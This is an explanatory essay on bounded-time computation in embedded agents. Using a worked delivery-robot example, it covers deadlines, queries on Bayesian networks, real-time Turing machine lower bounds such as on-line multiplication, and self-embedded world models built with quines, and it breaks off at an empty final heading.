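# Bounded-time computation in embedded agents: why a query on a world model may take longer than the decision allows

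## An agent, its world model, and the questions it must answer in time

Bounded-time computation in embedded agents is a topic in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what a system needs to form beliefs and choose actions well, and it draws heavily on the theory of computation. An embedded agent is part of the world it models and acts on. Its reasoning is a physical process in that world, and everything else keeps changing while the process runs. The agent can therefore have a correct description of its situation and still lack the answer it needs when it must act.

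Consider a delivery robot that drives at 10 metres per second toward a crossing. A pedestrian may be standing in its lane 11 metres ahead, and the robot can either brake or drive on. How long it has to choose follows from the physics of stopping. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give the stopping distance as

v² / (2a) + vL

where v is the speed, a is the strongest deceleration the brakes allow, and L is the delay between sensing and acting. If the brakes take off 5 metres per second every second, the first term comes to 10 metres, and each tenth of a second of delay adds one more. The robot stops short of the pedestrian only if it starts braking within a tenth of a second.

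Real driving software works to limits of about this size. *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part I* (2023) calls for a reaction within 100 milliseconds, and *COLA* (2023), a study of delay in such systems, gives 150 milliseconds as the usual ceiling. In a driving simulator, Weng and Yun found that their vehicle completed 92 to 100 per cent of its routes with delays of up to 100 milliseconds, but at most about 8 per cent at 200 milliseconds. That drop is too steep to put down to chance, even with only twelve runs for each configuration. However, the vehicle also received commands less often at the longer delays, so the experiment does not separate the effect of acting late from that of acting rarely.

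### Decisions, deadlines and fallback actions

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian describe an agent by a function that assigns an action to every history of percepts, where a percept is whatever the sensors deliver at one moment. The function assigns an action even at moments when the agent is still calculating, though this may be a null action. A robot that computes for half a second and then brakes therefore has a different agent function from one that brakes at once, even though both choose to brake.

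A decision is the choice of one action, at one moment, from those available. Its deadline is the latest time at which the action still counts. In Russell and Subramanian's formal definition of a fixed deadline, an action has the same utility (a number for how good the outcome is) whenever it is taken before the deadline, and has no effect afterwards. The robot's deadline fits this definition only roughly. If the robot starts to brake after two tenths of a second, it has 9 metres left and reaches the pedestrian at about 3 metres per second instead of 10, which is bad but clearly better than not braking. Many real deadlines are soft in this way, and treating them as hard is a simplification that keeps the arithmetic manageable.

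The fallback action is what the agent does by default if its computation has not finished. Much of planning theory does not need one, because it assumes that the world's state changes only when the agent acts. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider et al., 2026) calls such a world synchronous. The paper's real-time environments change at fixed intervals whatever the agent is doing, and apply a null action if its reasoning is unfinished. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish et al., 2026) uses nearly the same rule. The environment defines the fallback, which is typically to do nothing.

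Schneider and colleagues also trained a language model to play two simple arcade games that waited for its moves, then measured how much reward it lost when the games kept running while it reasoned. At the fastest setting, where the game advanced after every 50 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, the model lost at least 97 per cent of the reward it had earned at the slowest. A copy trained under time pressure, with some other changes to the method, lost 18 per cent on the kinds of task it had practised. The rules were the same at every speed, so ignorance of them cannot explain the loss.

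If the delivery robot does nothing, it keeps driving at full speed. Designers of driving software prefer an emergency stop as the fallback. Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe one that runs on duplicated components, some of them on a second control unit. They consider such a mechanism necessary because calculation times in these systems vary so much that nobody can rule out an occasional missed deadline.

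### A world model small enough to check by hand

A world model is a probability distribution over the states of the world, written as a finite set of equations or as a program. One common form is the Bayesian network. It consists of variables, arrows from each variable to those that depend on it directly, and a table for each variable with its probabilities given the values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point at it. Dechter (2013), in *Bucket elimination*, writes the probability of a complete state of the world as the product of the matching table entries:

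P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Suppose the robot's network has three yes-or-no variables: whether a pedestrian is in the lane, whether there is glare on the camera, and whether the camera software raises an alarm. The numbers are invented. A pedestrian is in the lane with probability 0.1, and there is glare with probability 0.3, independently of the pedestrian. The alarm depends on both.

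| Pedestrian | Glare | Probability of the pair | Probability of an alarm, given the pair | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.0630 |
| yes | yes | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.0240 |
| no | no | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.0063 |
| no | yes | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.0675 |

Now the alarm sounds. To find the probability of a pedestrian given the alarm, add the products in the rows with a pedestrian and divide by the sum of all four:

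P(pedestrian | alarm) = (0.0630 + 0.0240) / 0.1608 ≈ 0.54

The alarm has raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.54. The network doesn't store the second figure, so the robot has to calculate it by multiplying and adding the six numbers that determine it (the two prior probabilities and the four for the alarm) before it can use the result.

### Kinds of query

A query is a question put to the world model. Four kinds matter most for an agent that has to act:

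- **The probability of one variable**, with no evidence given. The robot's alarm sounds with probability 0.16, the sum of the last column.
- **A probability given evidence**, such as the 0.54 above.
- **The most probable explanation**, which is the single likeliest complete state of the world given the evidence. After an alarm it is "no pedestrian, glare", since 0.0675 is the largest product.
- **The action with the highest expected utility**, where each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability.

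An agent can easily choose the wrong query. After the alarm, a pedestrian is more likely than not, yet the most probable explanation contains no pedestrian, because the probability of "pedestrian" is split across two rows. *BayesL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2025) distinguishes the most probable explanation from the maximum a posteriori assignment, which gives the most likely values of some chosen variables after summing over the rest. For the pedestrian variable alone, the second query returns "yes".

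The fourth query needs utilities. Suppose braking has a utility of −1 whatever happens, hitting the pedestrian has a utility of −50, and driving on through an empty lane has a utility of 0. After an alarm, driving on has an expected utility of 0.54 × (−50), or about −27, so the robot should brake. With no alarm, the probability of a pedestrian falls to about 0.015 and the expected utility of driving on is about −0.8, so the robot should keep going. A robot that treated the most probable explanation as true would drive on in both cases.

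Queries also differ in the work they require. Computing a probability takes only sums of products, while finding the most probable explanation means maximizing over the products instead of summing them. Choosing the best action requires both summing and maximizing, and *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees* (2013) shows that the two alternate when there are several decisions in a row.

Suppose the alarm sounds, the robot's program needs 0.15 seconds to work out that it should brake, and its fallback is to drive on. The calculation is still unfinished at the 0.1-second deadline, so the robot drives on and incurs an expected loss of 27, even though its model is correct and its program has no errors. If the fallback were to brake, the delay would add no loss here, but the robot would stop unnecessarily whenever the slow calculation would have returned "drive on".

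### Why an agent smaller than its world cannot reason as classical theory assumes

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difficulty through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because the game does not contain him. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

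The delivery robot is in Emmy's position. Yano and Azumi report that calculation times in driving software depend on the number of objects in view, the state of the hardware and the other programs running. A crowded crossing therefore gives the robot more to compute and also slows its computation, which could not happen to Alexei.

Classical theory here means Bayesian decision theory. The agent starts with a collection of hypotheses about the world and a probability for each, rules hypotheses out or reweights them as evidence arrives, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The purest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which does this over all computable environments. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not be part of any environment it considers.

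Demski and Garrabrant find two assumptions in this theory that an agent like Emmy cannot meet. The first, realizability, is that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. A fully detailed model of the world would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself. Without realizability, some guarantees about predictive accuracy still hold, but the agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated and its beliefs can oscillate forever. The second assumption, logical omniscience, is that the agent knows every consequence of its own beliefs. Under this assumption, a Bayesian who accepts the six numbers in the robot's network already knows the 0.54 that follows from them.

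The argument about size is the weaker of the two, at least when the model is a set of rules and not a detailed copy. A short list of rules can describe a world far larger than the list. John Wentworth's *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model* gives a finite model of a world that contains the machine storing the model. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent might know the true physics and initial conditions of its universe and still be able to infer the consequences only very approximately. They call this logical uncertainty. Compressing the model does not remove it, because the agent must still compute what the rules imply.

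They object to AIXI because it describes an agent much bigger than its world, and so leaves out problems that a smaller agent has to solve. They don't object that nobody could run it, and a theorist can learn a good deal from an idealisation that no computer will ever execute. One thing AIXI leaves out is the time that reasoning takes. In the classical formula, the best action is the maximum of a function, and finding that maximum takes no time.

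### What it takes to compute an answer

The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines each step from the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head. The machine halts when it has no rule to apply, and its output is whatever is then on the tape. Some programs never halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will halt on that input. A function is computable if some Turing machine halts with the right output on every input.

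A program that is certain to halt may still run for any number of steps, so a computable answer can take longer than anyone can wait. Whether it does usually depends on how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps is at most a fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential if adding one to n multiplies the number of steps by a constant, as with 2ⁿ.

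The robot's network has 30 yes-or-no variables, each with at most three parents, so the model needs at most 240 numbers. The full table, with one row for every combination of values, has more than a billion rows. A program that adds up a billion rows per second needs about one second for that table, ten times as long as the robot has. With 60 variables, it would need about 36 years. At the same speed, a method that took n³ steps for n variables would finish the 60-variable case in about a fifth of a millisecond. There are better methods than adding row by row, though exact inference remains hard in general.

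Russell and Subramanian distinguish computable agent functions from feasible ones. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, and feasible if some program returns it at the right moment on the agent's machine. Far fewer functions are feasible than computable. Their example is a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to do so. Wentworth makes the same point about self-embedded models, where even a well-defined query may take longer to compute than the agent has for its decision. Specifying the model fixes the answer, so the question is why the agent may still lack that answer when it must act, and what it can do then.

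## Turing machines compared with machines that must read and write at every step

The standard Turing machine has no deadlines. Its whole input is on the tape before the first step, nothing new arrives while it runs, and its output is what is on the tape when it halts. To use such a machine to choose an action, the delivery robot would have to write down everything its sensors had reported, start the machine, and wait for it to halt before acting on the result. The value computed is the same whether the machine reaches it in ten steps or ten billion.

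This is a sensible way to define which functions a machine can compute, and it suits a task like sorting a list, where all the data are there at the start. It works poorly for an embedded agent, because new readings keep arriving and the agent is always doing something, even if only its fallback action. Giving the machine one reading at a time and taking the action it returns when it halts would not solve the problem, because each run could still last any number of steps, and the next reading would have to wait until it ended.

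### Input and output at every timestep

In *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model*, Wentworth adds three channels to the Turing machine so that it can't compute without also taking input and giving output. At every timestep, the machine receives k bits of input and k random bits, and emits k bits of output, where k is fixed. The head's next state depends on its previous state, the symbol on the tape and the bits that have just arrived, and the output depends on the head's state. The machine therefore gets only one step of computation between successive inputs and between successive outputs. Wentworth thinks this makes it much more like a processor or a brain than the usual model.

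A machine that must write at every step has to emit something even before it has an answer. Wentworth's example uses two output bits. The machine emits "00" until its calculation is complete, then "10" if the answer is zero or "11" if the answer is one. This code lets a calculation run for as long as it needs, but it makes the delay part of the output. A machine that first emits "11" at step 5 and a machine that first emits it at step 50 produce different output sequences, though under the standard definition they would compute the same value.

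Inputs also pile up while the machine works. Suppose the robot's camera delivers a frame every 0.1 seconds, and the program processes the frames in order, taking 0.15 seconds for each. After 10 seconds the camera has delivered 100 frames and the program has finished 66. The next frame in the queue is 3.3 seconds old, and the robot has driven 33 metres since the camera took it. More memory would only make room for a longer queue. The program could instead skip to the newest frame each time. Its information would then be less than a quarter of a second old, but it would ignore about a third of the frames.

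### On-line and real-time machines

In the 1960s, computation theorists studied machines that alternate between reading and writing. An on-line machine must produce each output symbol before it reads the next input symbol. A real-time machine is an on-line machine that takes at most a fixed number of steps per symbol, however long the input is.

The on-line condition restricts the order of events but not the machine's speed. An on-line machine can take arbitrarily long on one symbol because it can delay reading the next. The robot can't delay the next camera frame, so the real-time condition describes its situation better.

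A good average speed is not enough to meet that condition. Paturi, Seiferas and colleagues (1990), in *Milking the Aanderaa Argument*, point out that a fixed limit per symbol guarantees a total time proportional to the number of symbols, but that the converse is false. For example, a binary counter changes one digit when it goes from 1000 to 1001, but four when it goes from 0111 to 1000. Over a long run, it changes fewer than two digits per increment on average. However, going from 1,048,575 to 1,048,576 changes 21 digits. If each change takes one step and the machine has five steps per increment, this simple counter will miss the limit on that increment, even though its average is well below five.

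### Adding and multiplying as the digits arrive

The classic comparison between on-line and real-time computation uses arithmetic. Two numbers arrive one pair of digits at a time, lowest digits first, and the machine must output each digit of the answer before it reads the next pair.

A machine that must read and write at every step can do addition in real time. To add 478 and 356, it first reads 8 and 6, which make 14, so it writes 4 and carries 1. Next, 7 + 5 + 1 makes 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1. Finally, 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8, and the answer is 834. The carry never exceeds 1, so the machine needs one bit of memory and the same few steps for each pair of digits, however long the numbers are.

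If the highest digits came first, no machine could add on-line, however fast it was. The sum 4999 + 5000 is 9999, while 4999 + 5001 is 10000, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits to arrive. An agent can also be late with an answer because the information it needs has not reached it yet.

Multiplication with the lowest digits first does not have that problem. Number the positions from 0, and call the digits of the two factors a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on. The product's digit in position j comes from

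a₀bⱼ + a₁bⱼ₋₁ + … + aⱼb₀

plus whatever the machine has carried from lower positions. Every digit in this sum has already arrived, so the machine lacks only the time to combine them. The lowest position needs one small product, the next needs two, and the millionth needs a million. A machine that works through them one by one will exceed any fixed limit sooner or later, and for n digits it computes about n²/2 products in all.

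Much faster methods exist. *Fast On-line Integer Multiplication* (Fischer and Stockmeyer, 1974) shows how to turn an off-line method, which may read both numbers in full before it writes anything, into an on-line one. The conversion works for any off-line method whose running time grows regularly enough, and it multiplies that time by a factor of order log n.

But no method can multiply on-line in a fixed number of steps per digit on a multitape Turing machine, which has a fixed number of tapes, each with its own head. The proof uses an "overlap" argument that Cook and Aanderaa (1969) introduced in *On the minimum computation time of functions*. Paterson, Fischer and Meyer (1974) improved the argument in *An Improved Overlap Argument for On-line Multiplication* and proved that the mean time to multiply two N-digit binary numbers on-line is at least cN log N, for some positive constant c.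 The average time per digit therefore grows at least in proportion to log N and eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

### The overlap argument

The argument works by counting how often the machine must return to cells it has used before. In a stretch of 2ℓ consecutive digit pairs, some of the product digits due in the second half depend on digits that arrived in the first half. Apart from the few bits in its internal state, the machine can access those earlier digits only by returning to cells it visited during the first half.

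In one special case, the second factor is a 1 followed by ℓ zeros. The product is then the first factor shifted up by ℓ places, so in the second half the machine must output exactly the digits of the first factor that it read in the first half. If those digits are random, the machine must carry ℓ digits' worth of information from the first half to the second. Each cell holds only one symbol from a fixed alphabet, so the machine must return to at least cℓ cells, for some constant c > 0.

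A real-time machine has time for that on one stretch, since the number of returns is only proportional to the stretch's length. The logarithm comes from applying the same reasoning at every scale. If n is a power of two, the whole run of n digit pairs can be divided in the middle, then each half in its middle, and so on. The stretches at each scale together cover all n pairs, so the machine makes at least some constant times n returns across their midpoints. There are about log₂ n scales.

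This count includes each return only once, because a return to a cell and the most recent earlier visit to that cell lie on opposite sides of the midpoint in only one stretch, the smallest that contains them both. The total number of returns is therefore at least a constant times n log n. Every return takes a step, so the running time is at least that long.

A second factor consisting of a 1 and ℓ zeros forces this behaviour at only one scale. A second factor with a 1 in positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 everywhere else, forces it at all scales at once. If we ignore carries, the last output digit of a stretch depends on only one of the unknown digits from the first half. Once we know that digit, we can work backwards through the outputs and recover the others. Carries make a full proof for multiplication more complicated.

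### How the bound depends on the machine

This theorem applies to multitape machines, but not to all hardware. *A One-Dimensional Real-Time Iterative Multiplier* (Atrubin, 1965) describes a row of identical cells that multiplies arbitrarily long numbers in real time, lowest digits first. The number of small products needed for a digit grows with its position, but so does the number of cells available to compute them simultaneously. A multitape machine has a fixed number of heads, however long the numbers are. Atrubin's design needs more cells for longer numbers, and an agent usually cannot add hardware in the middle of a decision.

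The number of tapes also matters. According to Paturi and colleagues, Michael Rabin showed in 1963 that a second tape lets a machine do things in real time that it could not do with one, and about a decade later Stål Aanderaa proved the same for every further tape. His task was to operate several stacks, which are stores where the machine can add or remove items only at the top. A machine with one tape fewer than there are stacks can't respond to every command within a fixed number of steps. Extra tapes don't change which functions a Turing machine can compute, and two tapes can do the work of any fixed number with a slowdown of only order log n.

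A modern processor can jump to any address in its memory, while a tape head has to move there cell by cell. Clifford and Jalsenius (2011), in *Tight Cell-Probe Bounds for Online Integer Multiplication and Convolution*, extended the lower bound to machines of this kind. They used the cell-probe model, which charges only for reading or writing a memory cell of w bits and treats all other computation as free. A task that is slow even on these terms is at least as slow on an ordinary processor. For digits of δ bits each, they showed that on-line multiplication needs an average of at least order

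(δ/w) log n

memory accesses per digit, and that in their model this is also enough.

When each digit fills a whole memory cell, δ equals w and the time needed per digit grows with log n. But if the digits are single bits and a cell holds log₂ n bits, about enough to store an address, the expression is constant and the theorem no longer rules out multiplication in real time.

Arnold Schönhage's storage modification machine has a memory made of nodes joined by pointers, which it can redirect as it runs. In 1979 Schönhage found that such a machine can multiply two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n. This bounds the total time but does not guarantee that each digit appears on time. Fischer and Stockmeyer's conversion would not guarantee it either, because it adds a factor of log n to the running time.

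It is also unclear whether the on-line condition makes multiplication any harder on a multitape machine. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2021) gives an off-line method that takes O(n log n) time, and the fastest known on-line method is a little slower. A multitape machine cannot do on-line multiplication in real time, but nobody has proved that off-line multiplication needs more than linear time. Harvey and van der Hoeven cite the on-line bound as perhaps the best evidence that it does.

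Embedded agents often compare a stream of readings with a stored pattern, though they seldom multiply numbers with thousands of digits as the digits arrive. Convolution, a standard comparison, multiplies each of the last n readings by the matching number in the pattern and adds up the results. Clifford and Jalsenius require the answer before the next reading arrives, and find that for some patterns the time per reading has the same lower bound as multiplication. *Time Bounds for Streaming Problems* (2014) gives that bound for another measure of closeness, the sum of the absolute differences between the readings and the pattern. However, a machine needs only constant time per reading to check whether the last n readings match the pattern exactly. A robot with one processor may therefore be able to detect an exact match in real time but not measure how close the latest readings are to the pattern.

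These theorems prove that requiring output at every step can rule out a behaviour even when the function is computable and all the information needed has already arrived, however well the program is designed. The bounds grow slowly, though. For a pattern of a million readings, log₂ n is only about 20, and the theorems leave the constant in front of it unspecified. They don't explain why a particular robot misses a deadline of a tenth of a second.

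### Computable and feasible behaviours

Russell and Subramanian give a definition that covers any machine and any task. An agent consists of a program and an architecture, M, which runs the program and connects it to the environment. At each timestep the architecture does the following:

(new internal state, action) = M(program, internal state, percept)

Physical limits allow an agent's program to execute only a finite number of instructions per timestep. If the program has not reached a decision by the end of the timestep, the action may be null or a repeat of the previous one. Wentworth's machine has the same form as this agent, apart from its random bits. The head and tape make up the internal state, the k input bits are the percept, and the k output bits are the action.

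Running a program l on M produces an agent function, which Russell and Subramanian write as Agent(l, M). The behaviours that M can produce on time are then

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run }

Feasibility always depends on the machine, unlike computability, which is the same for all machines at least as capable as a Turing machine. Asking whether a behaviour is feasible therefore makes no sense without naming the hardware.

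A slow program still implements some agent function, though not the one its designer intended. Under tournament rules, Russell and Subramanian's slow but perfect chess program would keep searching after it had lost on time. The best possible player takes the clock into account, so the slow program implements a different and much worse agent function. Russell and Subramanian assert without proof that no program on a standard personal computer plays in the best possible way, but it is hard to see how one could.

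Their framework also covers actions that arrive regularly but too late to be useful. Because deliberation takes time, the action that follows a percept may reflect only much earlier percepts. The robot with a queue of camera frames could emit a steering command every 0.15 seconds, but each command would suit a place the robot had already left.

Complexity theory measures how running time grows and ignores constant factors, so it provides more information than computability alone but not enough to establish feasibility. A method that takes time O(n log n) needs at most C × n log n for some constant C, which could be 2 or 2 billion. Theorists leave C out because it changes with the machine and the details of the encoding, and they want results that hold despite such changes.

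A constant-factor change in running time can determine whether a program meets a deadline. Suppose a robot has 0.1 seconds to decide to brake, but its program takes 0.15 seconds. On a processor twice as fast, the same program takes 0.075 seconds and the robot stops in time. The function is computable on both processors, and the running time grows in the same way with the size of the problem, but the robot can brake in time only with the faster one.

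Harvey and van der Hoeven's multiplication method is an extreme example of an algorithm with a good growth rate but no practical use. The version they prove rearranges the digits into a grid with 1,729 dimensions. Even with two points along each dimension, the grid would have 2¹⁷²⁹ points, about 10⁵²⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They list improvements that would allow as few as nine dimensions, but say they did not try to produce a practical algorithm. A designer with a deadline would choose an older method with a worse growth rate.

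### Does interaction go beyond Turing machines?

Some computer scientists go much further and argue that the difference between standard and interactive machines refutes the Church–Turing thesis, at least as people commonly understand it. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can compute every function that anyone could compute by following a definite procedure.

Peter Wegner argued in 1997 that interactive systems can do more than any Turing machine, because a Turing machine accepts no outside input while it computes. Dina Goldin developed a model of such systems called the persistent Turing machine, which keeps the contents of its working tape from one input to the next.

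The standard definition of a Turing machine leaves out the effect of a machine's outputs on its later inputs. What a robot's camera records next depends on whether the robot has just braked, so nobody could write the full input on a tape before the run begins. A theory of agents needs to represent that dependence, and Russell and Subramanian's definitions do so by letting the environment's next state depend on the agent's action.

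The robot still computes nothing that a Turing machine cannot. At any moment, the robot has received only a finite history of percepts. We can write that history and the robot's program on the tape of an ordinary Turing machine and have the machine rerun the program from the beginning. If the program uses random bits, we include them in the history. The rerun rebuilds the robot's persistent memory and arrives at the same action. Since this works for every possible history, the robot's agent function is computable in the ordinary sense.

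A robot that watches an unending series of coin tosses and reports each one will almost certainly produce a sequence that no Turing machine could generate by itself. A defender of Wegner's view might point to this sequence, but its unpredictability comes from the coin. The robot only copies what it sees, and copying is about the simplest computable function.

The complexity theorists Lance Fortnow and Scott Aaronson have rejected the claim that interaction overturns the thesis. Aaronson compares interaction to making toast. A Turing machine can do that only with a toaster attached, but nobody would take this as a discovery about which functions are computable. The comparison is a little unfair to Wegner, because exchanging information with the world is much closer to computing than making toast is. But it does show the mistake of treating a new way to connect a machine to the world as a new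 class of computable functions.

The rerunning argument does not cover computation time. Suppose the robot's program takes one step for each percept. The ordinary Turing machine has to repeat all the earlier steps before each action, so a thousand actions take it about half a million steps instead of a thousand, not counting the overhead of simulating one machine on another. A robot that worked this way would compute the correct action for every history, but once the history grew long enough, it would miss every deadline.

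## How an agent can model a world that contains it, and what it can ask about itself

The delivery robot's small network includes the pedestrian, the glare and the alarm, but not the robot's own computer, which also affects what happens at the crossing. A robot that takes 0.15 seconds to choose ends up in a different place from one that takes 0.05 seconds. A complete model of the scene therefore has to include the computer that runs it. In *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model*, Wentworth shows how to write such a model for his Turing machine with input and output at every timestep.

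### The machine as a set of variables

The construction treats each part of the machine, at each timestep t, as a variable in a Bayesian network:

- Hₜ is the head, meaning its internal state and its position on the tape.
- Tₜ(x) is the symbol in cell x of the tape.
- Iₜ, Rₜ and Oₜ are the input bits, the random bits and the output bits.

The arrows into Hₜ and Oₜ follow the machine's update rules. The symbol in a cell depends on the cell's symbol one step earlier and, if the head was at that cell then, on Hₜ₋₁.

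The probability of everything that happens up to step n is then a product of initial probabilities and one group of factors, Fₜ, for each step from 1 to n:

P(history up to step n) = P(H₀) × ∏ₓ P(T₀(x)) × F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ

Fₜ = P(Iₜ | earlier events) × P(Rₜ) × P(Hₜ | Hₜ₋₁, Tₜ₋₁(p), Iₜ, Rₜ) × ∏ₓ P(Tₜ(x) | Tₜ₋₁(x), Hₜ₋₁) × P(Oₜ | Hₜ)

Here p is the head's position at step t − 1, and ∏ₓ is the product over all cells. Most of these factors are 0 or 1, because the machine is deterministic apart from the bits that arrive from outside. The factor for the inputs accounts for the rest of the world, whose state at each step depends on its own previous state and on the machine's earlier outputs. The next input depends on that state. All the arrows run forward in time, so no variable depends on itself, even though the world contains the model and the model describes the world.

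The tape is endless and the machine may run forever, so there are infinitely many variables. But the text that defines them is short, because the same rules apply at every step and in every cell. A machine with 100 internal states, two tape symbols, and two input bits and two random bits per step needs only one table for its head, with 100 × 2 × 2⁴ = 3,200 rows. Wentworth also assumes that only a finite stretch of the tape starts out non-blank. The head can change at most one cell per step, so only finitely many cells are non-blank at any time.

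### Lazy evaluation and recursive programs

No program could write out all these variables, but a program can keep the rules and compute a variable only when a query needs it, which is called lazy evaluation. Programmers use this for infinite lists. The rule "entry n is 2n" defines every even number, and a program that needs the 500th entry computes only that entry, 1,000. In Wentworth's model, a query about O₃ needs H₃, which needs H₂, the symbol under the head and the bits that arrive at step 3, and so on back to step 0. The program never has to look at a cell that the head did not visit.

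Wentworth also explains the idea with a made-up programming language whose programs he calls cluncs. A clunc is a list of named quantities with a rule for each. In one of his examples, x = 4, constant = 3, linear = 2x + constant, and result = x² + linear, so the result is 27. An operator called "do" overrides any quantity. Setting x to 2 changes the result to 11. Setting linear to 0 instead changes it to 16, because the operator discards the rule for linear and leaves the others in place. If some of the quantities are random, the clunc is a Bayesian network, and "do" represents someone intervening in the world to set a variable.

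A clunc can refer to other cluncs and also to itself. His factorial program, slightly shortened, has three lines:

- n = 4
- recurse = the result of this same clunc with n − 1 in place of n
- result = 1 if n is 0, and n × recurse otherwise

A query for the result uses five copies of the clunc, for n = 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and returns 24. The copy with n = 0 also has a rule for "recurse", which points to a copy with n = −1, so a program that evaluated every line would never finish. Lazy evaluation stops at n = 0 because the result there does not use "recurse".

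A few lines of code that use randomness can define a probabilistic model of unlimited size. For example, a clunc can toss a coin, return 1 for heads, and for tails return 1 plus the result of a fresh copy of itself. It defines infinitely many tosses, yet evaluating three copies is enough to find that it returns 3 with probability 1/8. Wentworth's own larger example is a circuit that adds 32-bit numbers. He describes one type of gate, builds a one-bit adder from copies of it, and chains 32 of those adders together, with noisy voltages throughout.

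Some queries to such a model never return. If someone sets n to −1 in the factorial clunc, the result depends on n = −2, which depends on n = −3, and no copy ever reaches 0. The model's text contains no error, and every query with n ≥ 0 still works.

### Putting the model on the machine's own tape

The machine can use the model only if the model is on its tape at step 0. But the model has to specify what is on the tape at step 0, including the model itself. Written out in full, the model would seem to have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on without end.

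Wentworth avoids the regress with a quine, a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. The trick also works in English:

Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who applies the instruction to the quoted phrase will write out the whole line, including the quotation. The phrase appears twice, once as an instruction to follow and once as text to copy, so no part of the line has to contain the whole line.

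The machine's tape can work the same way. One passage on it, D, describes the head's rules, the rules of the outside world and the reasoning program. The model specifies the initial tape as "the program described in D, followed by D". When a query needs a symbol from the part of the simulated tape that holds D, the program looks it up in the D it already has, so it needs only one copy.

Any program can use this trick. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem* proves that for every Turing machine M there is another machine, Q, that behaves on every input as M would if M received Q's description along with the input. Course notes from the University of Toronto use the theorem to justify an instruction called "GetSelf", which gives a program its own code but makes the program somewhat longer.

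### Whether an agent can fit inside its own head

Demski and Garrabrant sum up their argument about size as "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Wentworth's earlier *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* similarly presents the underlying challenge of embedded world models as the map being smaller than the territory. But in the later post, he argues that writing down a self-embedded model is not difficult, and that the central problem is finding algorithms that can answer more queries.

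The two positions can be reconciled. A memory of N bits cannot hold a separate N-bit copy of its own contents and have room for anything else, even with a quine. This size argument rules out an explicit record of the world's present state, but it does not rule out a compact set of rules.

One reader of Demski and Garrabrant's essay objected that a fractal contains exact miniature copies of itself. Another replied that this works only for infinite sets, while real computers have finite memory. The reply seems right, but there is also a finite counterexample. Suppose the agent runs a long program, A, and a shorter program, B, behaves identically. A's text can include an exact description of a world in which B makes the decisions, although B's own text could not. To use the description, the agent would have to work out that B behaves the same way as A, and no general method can decide whether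 two programs behave alike.

Finite memory is a bigger problem for running the model than for storing it. Wentworth's tape is unlimited, but a robot's memory is not, and a step-by-step simulation has to store the simulated memory as it changes. A robot whose memory is nearly full may hold the rules that determine its own future but lack the space to apply them step by step. Adding memory also enlarges the machine it has to simulate. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes a formal setting in which being part of the environment constrains an agent whatever its capacity. Demski and Garrabrant's slogan is thus mostly right about simulating the world in full, though it is wrong about representing it.

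### Must the model include the agent's inner workings?

In a discussion of an earlier post, a reader asked Wentworth why his world model had to contain a copy of itself, and suggested that it could treat the agent as a black box instead. Wentworth agreed that this was possible in theory, but said he would still need to know which outputs the box gives for which inputs to predict anything his actions affect. He also wanted a model that did not rule out any evidence in advance. If he saw a scan of his own brain, he would want to learn from it, and a model that treated him as a black box could not use the data.

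For the delivery robot, a black-box model could be the single rule "brake if the probability of a pedestrian is above 0.02". The threshold is 0.02 because the robot's utilities make a collision 50 times as bad as braking. The robot can use this rule to answer many queries instantly, but the rule omits how long the calculation takes. If a sensor shows that the processor has overheated and slowed down, the robot cannot infer from the rule that it will brake late.

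A designer could fix that by adding one variable for the delay, without modelling every step of the processor. For most purposes, this would be a better self-model than Wentworth's complete one. It doesn't always work, because the full list of inputs and outputs for a complicated agent is far too long to store, and the shortest exact summary of it may be the agent's program. A model that includes the program no longer treats the agent as a black box.

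A more serious objection is that the construction assumes a known model. Wentworth takes the machine's initial state as given, and someone has to supply the rules for the rest of the world. If those rules are wrong, the quine still gives the agent an accurate description of itself, but the rest of its world model is inaccurate. The world may also have started in a state with no short description, such as a million random bits. The agent must then either store all of them or give each a probability of one half. The second option takes little space, but it leaves the agent uncertain about everything that depends on those bits.

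A program may at least be able to learn the part of its model that describes the program. *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes* (Chandra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a "gauguine", a probabilistic program that repeatedly guesses its own source code. Its first guesses are almost certain to be wrong, but as it observes more of its guesses, it detects patterns and eventually identifies the code that produced them. Like any Bayesian learner, it can succeed only if it gives the right code some probability at the start. Theorists have also designed universal learning agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts. Neither approach supplies the rules of the outside world in advance, and Wentworth's construction proves only that a correct model can exist inside the world it describes.

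### Answers that arrive too late

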